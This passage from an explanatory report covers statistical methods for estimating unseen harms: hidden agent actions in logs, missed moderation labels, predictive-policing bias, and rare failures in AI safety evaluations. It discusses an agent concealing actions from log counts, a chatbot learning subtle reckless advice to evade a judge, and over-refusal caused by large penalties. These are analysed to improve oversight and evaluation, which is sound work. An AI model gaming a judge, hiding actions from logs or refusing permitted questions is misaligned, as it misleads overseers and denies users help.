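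Losing records in blocks made the range too narrow. When 12 consecutive actions disappeared together, the range contained the true count 55.9% of the time on back-office tasks. The formula treats each lost record as a separate event, but 12 records lost in one outage are closer to a single event. Widening the range to reflect differences between sessions, as in the live test, restored the figure to 95.2% in a repeat simulation. It did not help when all three logs recorded an unusually high or low share of the actions in the same session.

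Theodoro says that none of these failures shows in the output. That is slightly too strong for the tool whose actions no log itemised. The average range there was 334 actions wide, more than eight times as wide as in a comparison without the tool, so an analyst would probably notice that something was wrong, though not what. When loss was moderate and depended on the action, the output gave almost no sign of a problem.

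### When a sequence counter does better

If a trusted component numbers every action as it happens, capture-recapture is unnecessary because the last number is the total. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) applies the same idea in an internet standard that gives log messages signed sequence numbers, so a reviewer can identify messages that were sent but never arrived.

Often the only sequence numbers available are those on the surviving log entries. If entries 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 survive, then 4, 7 and 8 are missing, but the agent may also have taken actions after the ninth, and the analyst has to estimate how many. Gaps in the numbering also don't reveal actions that were never numbered.

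Theodoro compared a counter of this kind with the three-log estimate under several types of simulated loss. The percentages show how often each method's 95% range contained the true count. Because this comparison used a new set of random deletions, two of the percentages differ somewhat from the earlier figures for the same kinds of loss.

| Type of loss | Three-log estimate | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
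| Records lost one at a time | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Loss a fifth higher for actions the end state cannot show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| Blocks of 12 actions lost together | 57.4% | 0% |
| All three logs share one loss rate per session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions receive no number | 92.6% | 0.2% |

The counter is the better choice if it numbers every action and the log loses records independently of one another. In the first row, its range was about a third narrower. It still works when some types of action are lost more often than others, because a missing number leaves a gap whatever the action was. It does badly when records are lost in blocks, probably because if the block is at the end of a session, no later number shows the gap.

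In the live test, the two programs shared no counter, and analysts could see request numbers only on the telemetry records that arrived. A range based on gaps in those numbers contained the true count in 34 of 277 runs, and the capture-recapture estimate was closer to the true count than the gap count was in 223. The comparison partly reflects the data each method used, since the gap count did not use the end state.

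### Six conditions for a system's design

Theodoro derives six conditions from these results:

1. No trusted counter of all actions is available. If one is, the analyst should use it.
2. Records of the same action can be matched exactly, preferably by an identifier that the model cannot influence.
3. At least two logs itemise every type of action, and no log loses a whole batch of entries at once.
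4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the remaining actions are.
6. The stated range allows for losses in blocks.

An analyst has to check the assumptions behind the estimate by examining how the system works, because the estimate can look normal when one of them fails. The analyst needs to find out which programs take actions and by what routes, which component writes each log, how entries reach storage, and what could interrupt several logs at once. Theodoro provides a tool that checks part of this from a description of the logs. For example, it can flag two logs that depend on the same relay, but it can't verify that the description is accurate.

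The fifth condition is the hardest to check because it is the method's identifying assumption, which no data from the logs can test. Even knowing the design may not be enough to check it. In the live test, the end state showed 81% of actions from the last fifth of a session but only 44% of those from the first fifth, because later work had more time to overwrite the early actions. The estimates were still accurate because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some sessions early and others late.

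The estimate would have been about 32 actions too low for every 100 that telemetry lost if an outage had removed only the first fifth of every session, and about 44 too high if it had removed only the last fifth. If a company's agents all start work at nine o'clock, an outage could hit the same part of every session, and the count could be badly wrong even if the company meets the other five conditions.

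Analysts can allow for some dependence between logs by reporting a range of totals, as with other capture-recapture estimates. In half of the live runs, the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exact was between 0.83 and 1.29, so allowing for a modest range of odds ratios would often have been enough. Another system could need a much wider range.

### Limits of the live test

All the live results come from one experimental system on one laptop, with one outage in each two-minute run. Theodoro chose the estimator after pilot runs on the same system. All six conditions held at once in the main test, so that test can't show how much each one mattered. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from every list, but this figure reflects the outages and tickets that Theodoro chose and doesn't indicate how much real companies' logs miss.

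The sessions were also replays. A working agent might respond to a fault by retrying or doing something else, which would change both the number of actions and the chance of recording them. Nothing in the live test deliberately deleted or falsified a record, and the earlier simulations included only one weak attempt to make an agent undermine the count. The results therefore offer little reassurance about an agent or operator that wants to conceal something.

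Even an accurate count of hidden actions doesn't show whether any of them were harmful, which is what a safety investigator most needs to know. An estimate of 22 hidden actions could cover only routine corrections, or it could include a wrongful change to a customer's account that a later ticket happened to reverse.

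## Using the estimates to correct training data

An estimate of how many harms are missing is enough to correct a published total, but it doesn't supply the individual examples that a classifier learns from. If developers estimate that moderators missed 120 harmful posts, they still don't have the text of those posts. They can use the estimate to decide how much weight to give the harmful posts that moderators found, and where to look for more.

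Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts in Spanish and 1,000 in Tagalog, and 100 posts in each language are harmful. Moderators catch 60% of the harmful posts in Spanish and 20% in Tagalog, so they label 60 and 20. If capture-recapture correctly gives a total of 200, the developer could multiply both counts by 200 / 80 = 2.5, or divide each count by the catch rate for its own language:

| | Spanish | Tagalog |
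|---|---|---|
| True number of harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled by moderators | 60 | 20 |
| One correction for both languages | 150 | 50 |
| Separate corrections | 100 | 100 |
| Separate corrections, with the Tagalog rate wrongly put at 30% | 100 | 67 |

The single correction gets the total right, but harm still looks three times as common in Spanish as in Tagalog. It also moves the Spanish count further from the truth, from 40 too low to 50 too high. Correcting each language separately removes the distortion if the catch rates are right. If the Tagalog rate is wrongly estimated at 30%, the Tagalog count is a third too low, which is still closer to the truth than the count of 50 from the single correction. The catch rates could come from overlapping lists within each language or from a random audit.

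*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to estimate, separately for each language, how much of a language model's output is made up. It multiplies the number of words or word fragments that a detector flags by the share of flags that are correct, then divides by the share of made-up text that the detector catches. If a detector flags 1,000 of 20,000 fragments, 60% of its flags are correct and it catches 40% of made-up text, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 1,500 fragments, or 7.5%. Training requires corrected examples, but this method corrects only the rate.

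### Weighting the harms that moderators found

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each labelled case as 1 divided by its catch probability. A labelled Spanish post counts as 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 posts and a labelled Tagalog post as 1 / 0.2 = 5.

The unlabelled posts need adjusting too, because 80 of the 980 in Tagalog are harmful. If training treats all 980 as harmless and also counts each of the 20 labelled posts five times, it has 100 harmful posts and 980 harmless ones, or 1,080 in total, when only 1,000 exist. The developer can correct this by also including each labelled Tagalog post as a harmless example with a weight of −4, which cancels four harmless posts. That leaves the true number of harmless posts, 980 − 80 = 900. The correction works only if the posts that moderators caught resemble the ones they missed, and negative weights can make training unstable.

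Large weights also add noise. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 80 weighted labels give about as much precision as 60 equally weighted ones. If moderators caught only 2% of harmful Tagalog posts, they would label about two, and each would have a weight of 50. The 62 labels in both languages would then give about as much precision as eight equally weighted ones. One more Tagalog label would add 50 harmful posts to the estimate, whether a moderator found another harmful post by luck or labelled a harmless one by mistake.

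Developers can cap the weights, but this brings back part of the undercount. With a cap of 10, the two Tagalog labels would represent 20 harmful posts instead of 100.

Weighting can't add examples of harms that moderators never catch. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful Tagalog posts are threats and 50 are scams, and moderators catch 40% of the threats but none of the scams. They label 20 posts, all of them threats. Weighting these by five gives 100 threats and no scams. The total is correct, but the classifier trains as if there were twice as many threats as there are, and it learns nothing about scams.

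The only remedy is to find some scams, and the estimate can help reviewers decide where to look. It implies that about 8% of the unlabelled Tagalog posts are harmful, compared with about 4% of the unlabelled Spanish ones. Reviewers who read 490 random unlabelled posts in each language would therefore find about 40 harmful posts in Tagalog and about 21 in Spanish. This may be the safest way to use an estimate, because a wrong catch rate would waste some of the reviewers' time but wouldn't add nonexistent harms to the training data.

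### Learning from labelled and unlabelled posts

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on cases known to be positive, here the labelled posts, and on unlabelled cases that may be positive or negative. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave a simple formula for it:

p(harm | x) = p(label | x) / c

Here x is the content of a post, p(label | x) is the probability that moderators have labelled a post like it, and c is the catch probability. The formula holds because a post gets a label only if it is harmful and moderators catch it, so p(label | x) = p(harm | x) × c.

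An ordinary classifier trained to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones estimates p(label | x). Because moderators miss four out of five harmful Tagalog posts, a perfect classifier would never score a Tagalog post above 20%, even if it were a blatant threat. A filter that removes posts scoring above 50% would then remove no Tagalog posts. Dividing the scores by 0.2 corrects for this. A score of 12% becomes a 60% probability of harm, so the filter removes the post.

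Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, as Elkan and Noto point out. If reviewers read the 100 highest-scoring posts, this correction would still give them the same 100 posts.

Elkan and Noto also show how to use unlabelled cases in training. The probability that an unlabelled post is harmful is:

(1 − c) / c × p(label | x) / (1 − p(label | x))

For a Tagalog post with a score of 12%, this is 4 × 0.12 / 0.88, or about 55%. It is slightly below 60% because the lack of a label is weak evidence that the post is harmless. The developer puts the post into the training data twice, once as harmful with a weight of 0.55 and once as harmless with a weight of 0.45.

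The formula assumes that the labelled posts are a random draw from all harmful posts. Elkan and Noto call this "selected completely at random", and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes it as a standard assumption. The assumption fails if a developer pools the two languages and uses the overall catch rate of 40%. A Spanish post with a true 60% probability of harm gets a score of 36%, which the formula converts to 90%, so the filter removes it. A Tagalog post with the same true probability gets 12%, which becomes 30%, so the filter leaves it in.

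Elkan and Noto suggest estimating the catch rate by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled cases that it hasn't trained on. In a test on artificial data with a true catch rate of 0.2, this gave 0.193 from only 20 labelled cases. But their derivation assumes that any case with the same content as a labelled one is certain to be positive. If posts like the labelled ones are harmful only 60% of the time, the average score in Tagalog will be 0.12 instead of 0.2, and the estimated number of harmful posts will be 167 instead of 100. A capture-recapture estimate or an audit doesn't need this assumption, so either could be a better source for the catch rate.

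Newer methods let the catch probability vary from case to case. *PUe* (2026), for example, combines positive-unlabelled learning with inverse-probability weights, scaled to a common total. These probabilities are hard to obtain. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that earlier methods either have to estimate them for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about how cases get labelled. Capture-recapture could estimate them for each stratum, if its own identifying assumption holds.

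### Comparing groups with only one list

A developer can sometimes estimate how catch rates compare between groups without a second list. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, did this with hospital records. They cite an estimate that doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases of partner violence, and the share differs between racial groups. Their model resembles Elkan and Noto's, but each group has its own catch rate:

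p(diagnosis | symptoms, group) = p(violence | symptoms) × c(group)

Suppose doctors diagnose partner violence in 12% of women with certain injuries in one group and 4% of women with the same injuries in another. If violence is equally likely to have caused those injuries in both groups, doctors catch three times the share of cases in the first group that they catch in the second. The actual shares remain unknown. Violence could cause 20% of the injuries, with doctors catching 60% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second, or it could cause 40%, with doctors catching 30% and 10%.

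The method can therefore estimate how much more common violence is in one group than in another, but not how many women suffered violence. It assumes that doctors make no false diagnoses, that they are equally likely to catch every case within a group, and that the same symptoms mean the same probability of violence in every group.

Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to women in two sets of emergency department records. Before they excluded men and children, one set had 33.1 million visits across the United States and the other had about 293,000 visits to a Boston hospital. In the national records, they estimated that partner violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as among other patients. The estimate for the Boston records was 2.65 times. Their estimates also showed that violence became less common as income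 rose, as earlier research had found, whereas the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend.

That agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a check against an independent count. The researchers also tested the method by simulating under-diagnosed conditions on real hospital records, so they knew the right answer. The method stayed accurate, while some older methods gave ratios more than four times too high. If the same injuries are more often due to violence in the group where violence is more common, the method underestimates the difference between groups, so Shanmugam and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on the disparity in that case.

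*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also applied the method to 400,000 comments from news sites. The estimated rates of toxic speech were highest in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people. A moderation team could use the method in the same way, although annotators who mark harmless comments as toxic would break its assumption that there are no false positives.

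A developer could also combine the method with capture-recapture. If overlapping lists give a reliable catch rate of 60% for Spanish, and the comparison shows that Spanish posts are three times as likely to be caught as similar Tagalog posts, the Tagalog rate is 20%. But the developer would need a way to match similar posts across the two languages, and a translation that loses the threat in a Tagalog idiom would distort the ratio.

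### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police use its forecasts to help decide where to patrol. If the records are uneven, the forecasts will be too. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this with drug crimes in Oakland, California. In two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. But estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city.

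They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor, on the arrest records. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a further simulation, patrols found 20% more crime in the places the algorithm targeted, and those crimes went into its data. The algorithm then predicted with growing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already chosen.

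One weakness of the survey-based comparison is that it assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use any of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether software or human analysts chose the places. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same uneven records.

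Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why such a loop never corrects itself. They model recorded crimes in two areas as red and black balls in an urn. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of balls of each colour. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the area with the 11% rate.

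Their solution is a form of inverse-probability weighting. Suppose 90 patrols go to area A and 10 to area B, and each has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The police record nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90% leaves an average of 0.9 records per area, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In simulations with the Oakland data, this filter brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct ratio on average, though they were still noisy. Without the filter, adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

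An AI developer can get into the same loop by reviewing only conversations that a classifier flags and then retraining the classifier on what reviewers find. Unlike the police in Lum and Isaac's study, the developer can decide in advance how often to review each kind of conversation, so it knows part of the catch probability exactly. It can avoid the loop by also reviewing a random sample of low-scoring conversations and weighting the results.

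Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs, and warn that their solution might fail otherwise. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when reporting rates vary. They point out that PredPol says it doesn't use drug offences or arrests, so they simulated crimes that victims report. They took the crime and reporting rates from a survey in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. A model similar to PredPol's then chose the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares where it predicted the most crime.

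In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, the model found only 20% as many hot spots as there were, while in Kennedy, where 28% reported, it found 26% more than there were. Patrols did not influence the data, so these errors came entirely from differences in reporting.

Akpinar and colleagues also divided each square's predicted crime by the reporting rate for its district. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the model's hot spots were often in the wrong squares. If a square in Usaquén has ten crimes, victims report an average of 1.3. By chance, one such square may have no reports and another may have three, and dividing by 0.13 turns these into zero and 23 crimes. The researchers knew the district rates exactly, so a better estimate of those rates would not have helped. They conclude that finding the right squares would require a separate reporting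 rate for each one, and therefore surveys in hundreds of tiny areas.

Later simulations don't always include these differences. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses data from Baltimore but applies one reporting rate to all neighbourhoods, which it lists as a limitation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) searches for places whose records look unusual compared with those of similar places. Its results could suggest where to survey, but it doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing from the records.

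Even a good correction may have little effect if people don't trust it. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains were given the number of crime reports and the reporting rate for two imaginary neighbourhoods and asked which had more crime. If one neighbourhood has 120 reports at a rate of 75% and the other has 100 at a rate of 50%, for example, the true figures are 160 and 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it didn't. An algorithm that made the correction for them didn't improve their answers on average, because the captains who needed it most tended to overrule it.

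### Harm classifiers and reward models

As of December 2026, no published harm classifier or reward model appears to use capture-recapture to correct its training data. (A reward model, which usually learns from people's judgements, scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it.) People may have applied the method to labels in other ways, since Theodoro cites a 2026 code repository called *Label-error capture-recapture*.

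The closest work on toxicity uses a fully labelled sample instead. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted harmful prompts into 15 categories. To save money, they gave each training prompt only its most obvious label, so a prompt about exploiting children for financial fraud might count only as illegal activity. Ten experts marked every category that applied to each of 15,063 other prompts. After a majority vote, these prompts had 1.6 labels on average, so a single label per prompt would miss more than a third of the labels.

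Kou and colleagues treat the missing labels as unknown instead of negative. They measure how common each category is in the fully labelled prompts, then add enough labels to the training data to match. If 8% of the fully labelled prompts involve fraud and there are 10,000 training prompts, they add the fraud label to the 800 that their model scores as most likely to involve fraud. On one dataset, the full method scored 0.50 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranks prompts, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method.

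The sample gives the number of labels to add, but the model's scores still determine which prompts get them, so an unusual kind of fraud that the model scores low will stay unlabelled. Kou and colleagues prove that adding labels this way does at least as well as treating missing labels as negative, but they assume that the added labels are no less accurate, which is the main thing a developer would want to know.

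Other researchers use language models to identify individual errors in existing labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used four models to relabel samples from four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. Removing or reversing suspicious labels improved the performance of models trained on the data by up to 4%.

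These datasets weren't about harm, but the approach could complement capture-recapture. If an estimate suggests that moderators missed 80 harmful Tagalog posts, a language model could flag candidates for people to check. If they confirmed 35, the developer would know that the search was probably far from complete. Without the estimate, the developer might think there was nothing left to find once the model ran out of candidates.

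### Penalties for harms that are rarely caught

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviours and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Suppose a chatbot earns 3 points for an abusive joke that users enjoy and 3 points for reckless financial advice that they like hearing. A judge catches 50% of the abuse and 5% of the reckless advice, and each catch costs 10 points. The average penalty is then 5 points for abuse but only 0.5 for reckless advice:

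| Penalty for each catch | Average reward for abuse | Average reward for reckless advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for both | −2 | 2.5 |
| 30 for both | −12 | 1.5 |
| 20 for abuse, 200 for reckless advice | −7 | −7 |

With a penalty of 10, training discourages abuse but encourages reckless advice. If both penalties are tripled, the average penalty for abuse is still ten times as high as the one for reckless advice, and training still encourages reckless advice. Dividing the original penalty by each catch rate, as in the last row, makes the average penalty 10 points for both behaviours. A reward model trained on incomplete labels can create the same imbalance if it penalises answers in proportion to p(label | x), because that probability already includes the catch rate.

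Very large penalties have a cost of their own when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose sound financial advice earns 2 points, refusing to answer earns nothing, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound advice:

| Penalty for each flag | Reckless advice | Sound advice | Refusal | Best for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 | Reckless advice |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Sound advice |
| 200 | −7 | −2 | 0 | Refusal |

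Fully correcting for the catch rate would teach this chatbot to refuse all financial questions, whereas any penalty between about 33 and 100 would favour sound advice. A developer therefore needs to know how often the judge flags harmless answers as well as how often it misses harmful ones. If the judge also flagged 5% of sound advice, no penalty would make sound advice the best choice, and the developer would need a better judge.

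Training can also make an estimated catch rate obsolete. Suppose half of the reckless advice is blatant, with a catch rate of 9%, and half is subtle, with a catch rate of 1%. At a penalty of 50, blatant advice earns −1.5 points on average, subtle advice earns 2.5 and sound advice earns 1. The chatbot learns to give subtle reckless advice, and the catch rate falls from 5% to 1%. If it gives 1,000 reckless answers both before and after training, the number the judge flags falls from 50 to 10. Dividing 10 by the old rate of 5% gives an estimate of 200 reckless answers, which wrongly suggests that reckless advice has fallen by 80%. The developer would have to re-estimate the catch rate after each round of training, with a method that doesn't rely on the same judge.

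### Correcting too much

Capture-recapture estimates can be too high, for example when analysts miss matches between lists or leave false reports in them. The developer will then think that the catch rate is lower than it is, and the correction will make harmless posts look harmful. Suppose the true catch rate for Tagalog is 20%, but the developer's estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Elkan and Noto's formula gives these probabilities of harm:

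| Classifier's score | Catch rate of 10% | Catch rate of 20% (true) | Catch rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 12% | 120% | 60% | 40% |

If the developer assumes a catch rate of 10%, a filter with a 50% threshold removes posts that score 6%, although seven in ten of them are harmless. If the developer assumes 30%, the filter leaves up posts that score 12%, although six in ten of them are harmful. Probabilities above 100% are a warning that the assumed catch rate is too low, but there is no such clear sign when it is too high.

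Overcorrection could be as unfair to Tagalog speakers as leaving the undercount alone, because they would lose more harmless posts than Spanish speakers or get more needless refusals from a chatbot. A cautious developer could send a post to a human reviewer if any plausible catch rate puts it above the threshold, and remove it automatically only if every plausible rate does. With catch rates from 10% to 30%, reviewers would see posts that score between 5% and 15%, and the filter would remove only those that score higher.

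## Using the estimates to correct safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will cause harm and how many kinds of failure the testers have yet to find. One model might fail once in 100 uses, always by giving the same wrong tax advice, while another might fail once in 100,000 uses but in hundreds of unrelated ways. Fixing one flaw would make the first model safe but would barely improve the second.

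### What zero failures rule out

Suppose testers draw 1,000 requests at random from those that users will make, and the model handles them all safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37%, so the test doesn't rule that rate out. For a rate of 0.3%, it is only 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 harmful events in 10 million uses.

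After n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the limit to three events in 10 million uses, the testers would need 10 million trials without a failure, so the test would have to be as large as the deployment. The true number of harmful events could be 30,000 or none, so the limit should not be read as an estimate.

It covers only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 events.

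### What existing test suites can rule out

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a model misbehave. Many red-team tests use a fixed set of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, and calculated how likely a harmful model would be to pass without a single failure:

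| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to get the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to catch a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, but none is large enough to catch one that occurs in 0.1%. To catch a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a suite would need about 14 times as many prompts as the largest of the eight. Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, and the table supports Kaur's defence of the benchmarks for common harms.

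Even these figures overstate how useful some of the suites are, because two of them don't directly measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest, XSTest, uses harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too often.

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is about 23%.

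An evaluation that finds no failures should also change people's minds very little when a harm is rare. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

### Prompts that resemble each other more than real use

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the model's responses to them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. If the test finds no unsafe responses,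 the upper limit on the rate of unsafe responses is then about 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur warns that the correction is only an approximation.

Developers' reports don't always contain enough detail for such a correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal from Claude 2, an old model. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic didn't report how many were harmful. There could have been from 4 to 20, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

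A more serious problem is that test prompts are rarely a random sample of what users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without a known relationship between test prompts and real queries, a clean test result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use. These suites are meant to imitate attacks, so ordinary queries may not be the right comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

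Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar point about attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to misbehave. Such a rate estimates something only if the testers state which distribution of attacks it refers to and what counts as success. If an attack works 2% of the time, testers who try it once per prompt will report a rate of about 2%. Testers who try it 50 times per prompt and count any success will report about 64% for the same model.

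### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Sampling many answers to each prompt can reveal harmful behavior that a single answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

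Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 from the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 from the original. Its weight is then 0.001. It appears about 50 times in 500 samples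 from the unsafe version, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably not have produced the answer at all.

In their tests, the method matched estimates from brute-force sampling using 5% to 10% as many samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised that chance to 28%.

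In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what will happen over many different prompts. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, and they look at how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm's magnitude by about the same factor.

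For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 typically has a probability of 1 in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harm about 1.7% of the time, although testers who ran each of their 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen it.

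Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. About a third of these forecasts were too low, while a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

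An error of a factor of ten is large, but finding no failures in 900 prompts would have given no forecast at all. The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. They did not study what happens when users' prompts differ from testers' prompts, or when attackers change their methods in response to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

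*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The probabilities varied substantially with the prompt distribution as well as the model, which is a reason to choose prompts carefully. The paper also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common behaviours are on prompts resembling real use, is less informative for rarer behaviours.

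### How many kinds of failure are left

To estimate how many kinds of failure testing missed, testers have to record how often each kind came up. Suppose random testing produces 400 failures, and reviewers sort them into 60 kinds. Thirty kinds occurred once, ten twice and twenty more often.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of failures:

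chance of a new kind = f1 / n = 30 / 400 = 7.5%

To see why, we can treat any of the 400 failures as the last one. It would have been a new kind of failure only if none of the others was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 400.

Chao1 estimates how many kinds are missing. It uses f1 and the number of kinds seen exactly twice, f2:

missing kinds ≥ f1² / (2 × f2) = 900 / 20 = 45

There are therefore at least about 105 kinds of failure. The formula is nearly the same as Chao's lower bound for overlapping lists, with each failure treated as a separate list. The true number is again probably higher, because some kinds are much rarer than others. The lower bound is also uncertain, because it depends on ten kinds that happened to occur twice. Its usual 95% range is about 78 to 175.

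The number of kinds can be much larger than the bound even when the Good-Turing estimate is accurate. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, of which three occur once and two occur twice. Good-Turing gives a 20% chance that the next answer will have a new meaning, close to the 21% they assumed. They spread that 21% over 21 unseen meanings, but Chao1 estimates only 9 / 4 = 2.25. Fifteen answers are too few to distinguish two or three missing meanings from 21.

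Testers can combine the Good-Turing estimate with a failure rate. If the model in the main example fails once in 1,000 uses, it will fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses. About 750 of those failures will be of kinds that the testers never saw. The calculation doesn't measure how serious these will be, so they could all be misspelt names, or one could be instructions for making a weapon.

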